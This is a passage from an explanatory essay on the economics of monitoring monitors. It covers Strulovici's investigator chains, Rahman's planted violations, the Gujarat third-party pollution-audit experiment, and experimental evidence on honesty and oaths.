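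In the basic chain, a monitor who says he found nothing is safe from punishment, even if he was bribed to say so. Strulovici also sketches a version in which the next monitor can investigate him too, so the fear of a fine can partly replace the reward. The proof that fines must grow now requires the detection rate for invented accusations and the detection rate for shirking or hiding evidence to add up to less than 100%. If both rates are 40%, some fine in every round must be at least 25% higher than the last, but if both are 60%, the proof no longer shows that fines must grow.

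Detection can be difficult even with good technology. Strulovici mentions in his 2016 abstract that body cameras have sometimes failed to show how much danger a police officer thought he was in. Bribes and neglect may be even harder to detect, since they leave no victim who complains.

The chain also has only one monitor at each level. Strulovici acknowledges that two or more might make collusion harder, though they would have to agree on a joint finding. Suppose two monitors both have proof against a colleague who faces a fine of 3, and each would earn 2 for revealing it. The colleague would have to pay them at least 4 in total, so he is better off accepting the fine. But if each monitor independently finds proof half the time, then in two thirds of the cases where anyone finds proof, only one of them does, and the colleague has to bribe only that one.

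The model also assumes that bribes work perfectly. In practice, no court will enforce a bribe. The monitor may take the money and report the offence anyway, or demand more later, and the person paying him may be secretly recording the exchange. If hiding the payment used up a third of every bribe, a reward of two thirds of the fine would be enough to prevent the deal, and the rewards in the example would no longer have to grow. The theorem therefore applies better to colleagues who have known each other for years and can return favours than to strangers.

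But threats can replace bribes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a monitor who knows about misconduct and an agent who can credibly threaten to retaliate if the monitor reports it. A reward larger than any bribe may still be too small for someone who fears for his job or family.

### Taking money from your own till

Someone who already knows the answer can check a monitor without hiring another one. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) starts with Ann, a restaurant owner who hires Bob to count the till every night because she is too busy to do it herself. Neither a bonus for reporting a shortage nor a flat wage would give him a reason to count.

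In Rahman's solution, Ann takes money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a shortage, and on the other nights only if he reports none.

Suppose that counting costs Bob $10 worth of effort and Ann takes money on one night in five. She pays $50 for a correct report of a shortage and $12.50 for a correct report that nothing is missing. If Bob counts and reports honestly, he receives $20 on average, which leaves him $10 after his effort. If he doesn't count, he also earns $10 on average, whichever report he makes. With slightly higher payments, counting is his best choice.

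Ann can take money less often if she offers a larger prize. If she takes it one night in a hundred, she must pay Bob at least $1,000 for correctly reporting a shortage, but his average pay is still about $20. Rahman shows that such schemes can make violations as rare as one likes, provided that payments can be as large as necessary. If Ann can never pay more than $1,000, she must take money at least one night in a hundred.

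Real thefts complicate the scheme only slightly. Suppose a cashier steals on 5% of the nights when Ann takes nothing. If Bob reports the shortage on one of those nights, he loses his pay, because Ann took no money. But he can't tell the cashier's thefts from Ann's, and Ann's are more common, so his best choice is still to report every shortage. Raising both payments by about 5% restores his incentive to count.

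In most workplaces, somebody else has to commit the planted violation. Rahman's main example has an owner, a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The owner usually asks Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to be idle. Friday gets paid only if the owner asked him to work and Robinson confirms that he worked. Robinson gets paid if his report matches the secret instruction, which he can find out only by watching Friday. Robinson does not have to watch every day. If Friday needs to be paid 1 to make a day's work worthwhile and Robinson watches one day in four, the owner can pay Friday 4 on the days when Robinson confirms his work.

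This avoids Juvenal's endless series of guards, since nobody has to watch Robinson. He might still find a shortcut that the owner cannot detect. Rahman answers that a shortcut is undetectable only if it produces the same reports as proper monitoring, whatever Friday does. The reports then reveal Friday's misconduct as often as they would under proper monitoring, so the owner does not need to prevent the shortcut.

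Ann's scheme also avoids the empty equilibrium that always remained when two investigators checked each other. She takes the money herself, so Bob has nobody to coordinate with, and guessing is less profitable than counting. The problem returns once the scheme depends on Friday because, as Rahman notes, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the secret instructions.

### What the owner must be able to do

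Ann has to keep her word. Only she knows whether she took money, so when Bob correctly reports a shortage, she could save $50 by denying that she took any. Rahman assumes that the principal, the person who designs and pays for the scheme, can commit to the contract. In the basic model, the principal can also prove what her instructions were. Ann could write down whether she took money and leave the sealed note with a neighbour before Bob starts counting, if Bob trusts the neighbour.

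The planted violation should also be harmless. Friday's idle days reduce the owner's output, so Rahman suggests that she could instead ask him to do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks. But a monitor who learns to check Friday's socks may stop checking whether he is idle. The planted violation therefore has to look exactly like a real one, which is easier to arrange harmlessly for missing cash than for murder.

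Finally, Friday and Robinson must not collude. If Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can collect his pay without watching. Rahman gives different payments that leave Friday no reason to share this information for free, but they cannot stop Robinson from buying it. Rahman says the owner can prevent this too if there is a second worker.

Strulovici also warns of corruption between the principal and the person under observation. Suppose a manager runs the tests on Ann's behalf. He could let the cashier steal, take a share, and record each theft as one of his planted tests. Bob would report every shortage correctly and receive his pay, but nobody would pursue the cashier.

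### Planted bombs, lost wallets and false results

Rahman collected many examples of planted violations. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors and sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols. Police investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand the wallets in. On MTurk, employers who pay people to judge the quality of images sometimes include images whose quality they already know.

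Forensic laboratories can do the same with evidence. In an ordinary proficiency test, analysts know they are being tested, so the result shows what they can do when they try. In a blind test, the laboratory's quality staff prepare a mock case and submit it as if it came from the police. The Houston Forensic Science Center began doing this in 2015. An analyst who invents results to save time then risks inventing one for a mock case, where the quality staff know the right answer.

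The federation could use this method on its own laboratories by sending them bottles from volunteers who have taken a banned drug under supervision. Even the laboratory with the last bottle would then have a reason to test it, as long as it could not tell an athlete's bottle from a volunteer's. But the federation would have to be honest about which bottles came from volunteers.

A similar problem arises when people pay strangers on a network to carry out computations and pay others to check the results. Computer scientists call it the *verifier's dilemma*. Suppose that checking a result costs 1 and finding an error earns 200. Checking is worthwhile only if at least one result in 200 is wrong. If verifiers check everything, those who do the computations stop cheating and errors fall below that rate. The verifiers then stop checking, which makes cheating profitable again.

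In 2017 Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed a system called TrueBit that deliberately introduces errors. In the example, if 1% of results contain a planted error, a verifier earns an average of 2 from each check, which costs him 1, so he keeps checking even if nobody has cheated for years.

This is easier than Bob's case in one respect, because anyone can repeat a disputed computation. A verifier therefore gains nothing by inventing an error, and the system does not have to pay him for correctly reporting that a result is right. But whoever submits the planted error knows where it is and could sell this information to a verifier, just as Friday could sell his instructions to Robinson. The verifier could then collect the rewards without checking any other results.

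### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Checks of this kind can also work where bribes and false reports are common. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average payment was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently did not take all the measurements.

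The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
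- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these *back-checks*. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited some factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups of auditors' readings with independent ones. Those factories' auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. The colleges' back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

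The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors moving to it. But some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

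Factories in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely closed factories or cut off their electricity for small violations, but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

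More frequent visits by the regulator did much less. In a second part of the project, retired staff of the regulator inspected randomly chosen factories about four times a year instead of twice. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) that the inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought the extra inspections had little effect because several steps still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

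The experiment tested the four changes to the audits together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had an effect of its own. Reported pollution had been falling under the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. This comparison is weaker than the main one because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time.

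The results also bear on Strulovici's assumption about bribes. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, so falling from the top group to the bottom would cost it at most 262,500 rupees, or about $5,250. A factory that feared closure could probably have paid more than that for a false report. Yet most false reports disappeared. The auditors may have feared losing their licences, although the experiment did not include this threat. Duflo and colleagues also point out that random assignment makes side payments harder to arrange. An auditor who has just met a factory's manager does not know whether it is safe to ask for a bribe.

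Back-checks resemble Ann's secret withdrawals. Duflo and colleagues note that they did not have to plant violations, because pollution already varies unpredictably between factories. To match the college's reading, an auditor had to measure the pollution himself. Factories also keep producing smoke and waste water, so a second team could take a fresh sample ten days later, which is not possible with an athlete's urine.

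But nobody checked the colleges, which the researchers hired and whose readings they treated as the truth. The colleges were somewhat independent, because they were licensed for a different class of factories and never competed with the auditors they checked. The experiment therefore shows that auditors respond to payments when an honest checker reviews their work, but not that payments could also have kept the checker honest. The finding that pollution fell also depends on the colleges, because they took most of the final measurements as well as doing the back-checks.

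Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors if the system ran for longer. The regulator would have trouble noticing, because a back-checking college that took a share of the bribes could copy the auditor's figures instead of taking its own samples, and the two sets of readings would agree perfectly.

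## How far rare audits and a few honest agents go

The auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully because honest colleges repeated one reading in five. Strulovici's impossibility result assumes that there will never be an honest check and that the truth never comes out in any other way. Both assumptions are extreme, since athletes occasionally confess and some laboratories would test their bottles even if nobody rewarded them for it. How much such honesty helps the federation depends on how rare it is.

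### When the truth comes out once in a hundred cases

Suppose the truth about an athlete becomes public in 1% of cases, whatever the laboratory reported. The federation promises the laboratory R if the truth comes out and matches its report. With an even prior and a test that is right 90% of the time, testing raises the expected payment by 0.004R, compared with 0.4R when the truth always comes out. R must therefore be at least 250 times the cost of the test instead of 2.5 times. For a test that costs 100, the minimum reward rises from 250 to 25,000. The federation still pays an honest laboratory 225 on average, because it pays 25,000 in 0.9% of cases instead of 250 in 90%.

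In practice, later evidence may confirm only one of the two possible reports. A doper may confess, but a clean athlete can rarely prove that he was clean. Suppose 2% of dopers confess and no clean athlete does. The federation can then pay 25,000 for a "doped" that a confession later confirms and a flat 250 for every "clean". A laboratory that writes either word without testing expects to earn 250. One that tests and reports honestly expects to earn 350, or 250 after paying for the test, so a slightly larger reward makes testing its best choice.

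Rare revelation helps even with the last bottle because it doesn't require a later report, but it costs more there. If the first laboratory honestly reported "clean", the chance of doping is down to one in ten, and the federation has to pay more for the less likely answer. It would have to promise the second laboratory about 13,900 for a correct "clean" and 125,000 for a correct "doped".

### One honest laboratory in twenty

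Now suppose the truth never comes out, but there is a 5% chance that the second laboratory is honest and will test its bottle and report the result whatever the payments are. Otherwise it reports the result of a coin toss. The federation pays the first laboratory R if the two reports agree. Testing was worth 0.32R to the first laboratory when its partner was certain to be honest, so with a 5% chance of honesty it is worth 0.016R. The first laboratory tests if R is at least 62.5 times the cost of testing, or 6,250.

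Strulovici's general rule is that if a later agent is honest with probability *p*, the rewards and punishments for earlier agents must be on the order of 1/*p*.

The average payment does rise here, because two laboratories often agree by chance. The federation would pay 3,225 on average for each honest report. It could instead pay laboratories 3,125 when they agree and fine them 3,125 when they disagree. This keeps the incentive the same and lowers the average payment to 100, which just covers the cost of the test.

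Dishonest laboratories do less harm if their reports are predictable. Suppose a dishonest second laboratory always writes "doped". A report of "clean" then proves that the second laboratory is honest. The federation can pay the first laboratory 312.50 when both report "doped" and about 12,200 when both report "clean", and the average bill is only about 405. The largest payment still grows roughly in proportion to 1/*p*.

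The federation needs these high rates only near the end of the supply. Suppose there are three bottles, and only the third laboratory might be honest, with a 5% chance. The second laboratory will test if the federation pays it about 16,800 for agreeing with the third on the answer the first one gave, and about 17,900 for agreeing on the other answer. The first laboratory can then count on an honest report from the second, so a payment of 312.50 is enough for it.

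A cap on rewards limits how rare audits or honest agents can be. Suppose the best and worst outcomes for a laboratory can differ by at most 10,000 and a test costs 100. To give the first laboratory a reason to test, one scheme needs the truth to come out in at least 2.5% of cases, and the other needs the second laboratory to be honest with a probability of at least 3.125%. These minimums fall in proportion to the cost of the test, so a chance of one in a thousand would be enough for either scheme if the test cost 3.

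### Whose honesty people believe in

The first laboratory cannot see whether the second one is honest, so it decides whether to test based on what it believes. A mistaken belief therefore works as well as a correct one. If everyone wrongly thinks the second laboratory is honest, 312.50 is enough to make the first laboratory test and report truthfully.

The belief does not change what the second laboratory does, because it still has the last bottle and no reason to open it. In Strulovici's terms, belief in honesty removes virtual attrition, the inaction that comes from foreseeing a shortage, but not the real shortage at the end.

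The public can also be misled if it mistakenly trusts both laboratories. If both reports are "doped", people think it 98.8% likely that the athlete doped, although the evidence supports only 90%. If the reports differ, they go back to 50% and ignore a good test.

Over time, the federation could notice a laboratory that tosses a coin, because a coin toss agrees with an honest report on only 50% of athletes, while two honest laboratories agree on 82%. But the second laboratory reads the first report before it writes its own. It could copy that report for a random 82% of athletes, report the opposite for the rest, and leave the same record as an honest laboratory without opening a bottle.

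The opposite mistake is just as harmful. Suppose the second laboratory is honest but nobody believes it. It tests its bottle and reports the result, but the public ignores the report and learns nothing. The first laboratory also ignores the report when deciding what to do, so it doesn't test. Strulovici concludes that learning requires agents to assign a high enough probability to others behaving ethically.

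### How a small loss of trust can end an inquiry

Because of these effects, a small loss of trust can do a lot of harm. Suppose the cap is again 10,000 and people think there is a 4% chance that the second laboratory is honest. The federation can still pay the first laboratory enough to make it test, and if it reports "doped", the views of the two fans who began far apart move much closer together. If a scandal then lowers the 4% to 3%, no permitted reward will make the first laboratory test, and the fans' views barely change. The fans hardly trusted the second laboratory before the scandal, but the scandal also deprives them of an honest report from the first.

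Strulovici uses this mechanism to explain how distrust can keep a society divided. In this account, a *cynical* citizen thinks that all investigators are non-ethical and that they know this about one another. The second belief matters because a citizen who thought both laboratories were selfish, but that the first trusted the second, would have good reason to believe the first laboratory's report. A cynical citizen has no such reason when evidence can run out.

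Officials can add to the distrust by destroying evidence. In 2005, the CIA's director of operations ordered the destruction of videotapes showing "enhanced interrogation" of two prisoners. People who already suspected the agency could then learn less from any later inquiry, even an honest one.

The theory predicts lasting division over who knew about a bribe, because documents and witnesses disappear. It is less able to explain why people disagree bitterly about vaccines and climate change, on which researchers can keep collecting new data. A cynic can reasonably doubt that scientific careers reward accuracy the way Strulovici's payments do, but then the problem is the incentives rather than a shortage of evidence.

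### A few committed players

In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small chance of meeting an unusual player can change how everybody plays. They studied games in which two players choose, a fixed number of times, whether to cooperate or cheat. If both are known to be selfish, they cheat from the first round. Their play can change if each thinks there is a small chance that the other plays *tit for tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move.

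With the same payoffs as before, players get 2 each in a round where both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 5 and the partner loses 3. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and there is a 5% chance that the partner plays tit for tat. If selfish players always cheated, a player who did the same would expect 0.25. One who cooperated until the other cheated would expect 7.15, because the 5% chance of 100 good rounds outweighs the likely loss of 3 at the start. So always cheating cannot be an equilibrium for selfish players. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any cheating has an upper limit, which depends on the chance of tit for tat but not on the length of the game.

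A long game therefore makes up for a small probability, as a large reward does for the federation. But Kreps's players see each other's moves, and a selfish player cooperates to keep his partner hoping for more cooperation. A laboratory that reports only once has no future dealings to protect. Even when a laboratory tests many athletes and does have future dealings to protect, nobody can see whether it opened the bottles, and it can imitate an honest record by copying.

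### When a doubt spreads honesty

Witnesses need much less incentive to tell the truth. Matsushima (2021), in *Epistemological Implementation of Social Choice Functions*, studied agents who all know the fact at no cost and report at the same time. Most or all of them are selfish, and any honest agents also care about money but feel slightly uncomfortable gaining from a lie.

Suppose two teammates both saw the injection. Each states the probability that the athlete doped, and the federation fines both in proportion to the square of the difference between their answers. A selfish teammate does best by stating the average answer he expects from the other. An honest one moves that answer slightly closer to the truth, say by one percentage point.

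If both are certainly selfish, they can agree on any figure, true or false. But suppose each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other is honest, and both start by expecting 40%. An honest teammate would say 41%, so a selfish one should expect 40.05% on average and say that. The honest one would then say more than 40.05%, and the selfish one would follow again. This process can stop only at 100%, so truth is the only equilibrium. The fines can be as small as the federation likes, because a witness has no cost to recover.

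Matsushima's result requires even less than a 5% chance. The agents' selfishness just must not be *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. All the agents may be selfish and know this about each other, as long as one of these statements is false. In Pei and Strulovici's example, a tiny doubt about a friend of the defendant spread in the same way, but it made everyone lie.

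The result depends on witnesses who already know the fact. Suppose instead that each teammate had to pay 100 to find out, and only honest ones did so. With an even prior and a 5% chance of an honest partner, a selfish teammate would pay to find out too only if the largest fine were at least 160,000. For laboratories that report in turn, the method does not help with the last bottle.

It also assumes that nobody lies for the sake of lying. *Social interaction and epistemology in information elicitation* (Matsushima, 2022) adds *adversarial* agents, who always report the opposite of what they know. Everyone else is either honest by nature or neutral. In one version of the model, a neutral agent copies whichever behaviour he meets more often. Suppose 40% of the people he meets are honest, 30% are adversarial and 30% are neutral. He becomes honest if the neutral ones have not yet adopted either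 behaviour, but he lies if they have started to lie, because 60% of the people he meets are then liars.

So the outcome depends on who meets whom, as well as on how many people are honest or adversarial. In Matsushima's example, people stand in a line with an adversarial person at one end and an honest one at the other. Everybody between them is neutral and meets only his neighbours. The pair that meets most often is nearer the honest end. Honesty reaches this pair first and spreads from there to every neutral person, even if honest people are far rarer than adversarial ones. If the adversarial person stops meeting his neighbour and instead meets somebody two places further along, lying reaches the pair first and spreads to every neutral person.

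The same limit applies to payments. Matsushima describes a rule that asks both agents the same question many times and scores most answers against the partner's previous answer. The rule makes selfish agents tell the truth in exactly those societies where copying would have made them honest. A planner who does not know which people are honest cannot extend this to more societies without risk, because the same rule would produce lies if honest and adversarial people swapped places.

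### How honest people are

The 5% figure was only an illustration, and experiments suggest that many more people resist a profitable lie. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which people privately made a random draw, such as a die roll or coin toss, and were paid according to the result they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers knew what a group of honest people would report on average.

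The data cover 44,390 people in 47 countries, who gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If people earn a dollar for each dot they report on a die roll, honest people average $3.50 and those who always report a six earn $6. The average result in these studies corresponds to about $4.09. If people flip a coin and are paid only for reporting heads, it corresponds to 62% reporting heads, so roughly a quarter of those who saw tails would have lied.

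Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. Two explanations survived, both of which combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. Even a non-ethical agent can wish to look honest, but that wish alone did not fit the data. Most theories that did fit include an aversion to lying itself, a preference that depends on the truth.

People who want to look honest are more willing to tell a lie that many honest people would also say, because it is less suspicious. When the share of draws with the high payoff rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to get it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A laboratory with the same motives would find it easiest to invent the result that everyone expects.

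In another of these experiments, researchers shifted people's beliefs about how often others reported the high payoff by more than 20 points, with no significant effect on what those people reported themselves. So people who lose trust in others do not necessarily start lying. Strulovici's mechanism can still operate, because it depends on what a selfish investigator expects to earn. But this result makes Matsushima's neutral agents, who copy the people around them, look less realistic, at least over a single session.

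The experiments also give some reason to worry less about adversarial agents. When the researchers could see the true draw, nobody lied to get less money. But people who wouldn't lie if it meant losing money may still lie when they have no money to lose by it.

### What an oath adds

If honesty varies, the federation might try to increase it. The largest experiment on oaths (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*) tested 21 promises on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, then reported their income and paid a 35% tax on the amount they reported. The tax went to the Red Cross, and participants could under-report as much as they liked.

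Without an oath, 31% of participants under-reported, compared with 19% under the most effective oath, which specifically mentioned honest reporting of the income from the sorting task. Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax payments significantly compared with no oath. Appeals to trust or to the participant's good character did little, and none of the elaborate oaths was clearly better than a plain promise to be honest.

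If laboratories were as honest as these participants, the federation could pay the first laboratory about 455 for agreement without an oath and 383 with the best oath. An oath would save some money, but most of the participants' honesty was present without one.

Other results are mixed. Zickfeld and colleagues cite an analysis of 124 effects that found a modest average benefit, which roughly halved under the strictest correction for unpublished failures. Field studies of tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud found inconsistent effects or none. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small benefit across several countries, but in one of its studies people lied more after an oath. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty*, an oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. That difference was statistically weak, though lies at the other player's expense fell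 by more than half.

Some people also find ways around an oath. Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, found that an oath greatly increased truth-telling in a game between two players. Those who broke it mostly avoided lies that the other player could detect and gave ambiguous answers instead. A laboratory could do this only if it were allowed to report "inconclusive" as well as "doped" or "clean".

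Nearly all of these experiments concern witnesses, not investigators. *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working* studied both lying and shirking. Online workers had to toss a coin ten times and report the number of heads, and the researchers used response times to identify workers who had not tossed it. The oath reduced the most blatant lies but not the shirking. This is bad news for the federation, because a non-ethical laboratory's first temptation is to skip the test.

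### Small sums and large ones

All these sums are small. In Zickfeld and colleagues' experiment, the tax at stake averaged about 24 pence per person. In Abeler and colleagues' data, the stakes range from a few cents to 50 dollars, and their size made almost no difference to how much people lied. This is good evidence that people weren't honest just because the sums were trivial, but it doesn't show what they would do for several thousand dollars.

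In the federation's scheme, the first laboratory stands to gain 6,250 from agreeing with the honest second laboratory, which does not stand to gain that reward. Relying on luck to agree is worth only half as much to the first laboratory, so it would pay up to 3,125, more than thirty times the cost of the test, to be sure of agreement. The reward has to be large because honest laboratories are rare, but its size also makes it worthwhile to try to corrupt them.

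The scheme works only if enough laboratories stay honest as the reward rises. With a test that costs 100, the reward multiplied by the share of laboratories that stay honest must be at least 312.50. If 5% stay honest when the reward is 6,250, that is just enough. If only 4% do, the federation needs to offer about 7,800, and if that sum leaves only 3% honest, it needs about 10,400. If the honest share falls faster than the reward rises, paying more makes the problem worse. It is encouraging that honesty changed little in experiments with stakes up to 50 dollars, but those experiments did not include anyone offering a bribe.

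Rare revelation is safer in this respect, as long as the truth comes out by itself. If an auditor reveals it, the laboratory again has someone to bribe.

### Choosing people and giving them a stake

Strulovici also suggests ethical education and better vetting of people in important posts. Vetting is difficult because whoever does it needs some way to recognise honest candidates. Past reports are not enough if a dishonest laboratory can produce the same record by copying. Secretly planted cases with known answers, as in the Houston laboratory, would give a better basis for choosing, provided the person who plants them is honest.

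Experts who care only about the public good can also reach bad outcomes, much as some scholars lie because they care about the truth. Strulovici cites a 1998 model by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which a group of public-spirited experts can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. If each expert also wants the group to follow their own advice, the only equilibrium is the one with the best outcome.

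It is easier to give people a financial stake in the truth about some facts than about others. An investor in a new product gains if it works, without needing an investigator to confirm it, because customers find out by using it. Strulovici sees this as an advantage of capitalism over systems that give people little to gain from being right. But a past event often has no such consequences. Whether an athlete doped last spring doesn't affect a laboratory's business unless somebody finds out. Strulovici adds that breaches of market rules can be as hard to detect and report truthfully as any other wrongdoing.

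Juries enlarge the pool of people who judge a fact. A juror lives among the people whom a guilty defendant might harm, so his interests may be closer to the public's than a career prosecutor's. A larger group is also more likely to include an honest member. If one person in twenty is honest, a panel of three includes at least one honest member 14% of the time, and a jury of twelve does 46% of the time. Strulovici notes that juries work only for questions that need little expertise. Jurors also learn about the crime from police officers and witnesses, so an honest jury can still convict on fabricated evidence.

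### Where people swear oaths

Strulovici's theory suggests that oaths should be more common where evidence runs out. Courts have them and physics does not, which fits.

Other cases fit less well. Zickfeld and colleagues list the Hippocratic oath, an oath for business graduates, and one that all bank employees in the Netherlands have had to swear since 2015. These oaths are mostly about how to treat patients and customers, and customers often discover bad investment advice when their money is gone. Historians depend on evidence that decays and disappears, yet they take no professional oath.

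In ancient Greece, people expected the gods to punish a false oath. This changes a believer's payoffs directly, because he thinks the gods know the truth without a report and know whether he checked it himself. If he thought there was only a 1% chance of punishment for swearing to the result of a test he never ran, a punishment 100 times as bad as running the test would be enough to make him run it.

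A modern court relies on prosecution for perjury instead of punishment by the gods. Prosecution depends on other people's reports, so Strulovici's problem arises again. Shogren, an economist who has tested the courtroom oath on people who watched a video, notes that little is known about whether the oath makes witnesses more truthful.

The threat of prosecution may also explain the pattern better than the availability of evidence does. A mathematician who testifies in a patent case swears the same oath as an eyewitness to a burglary, although anyone can check her calculation, while a historian who publishes a book on the Reichstag fire swears no oath.
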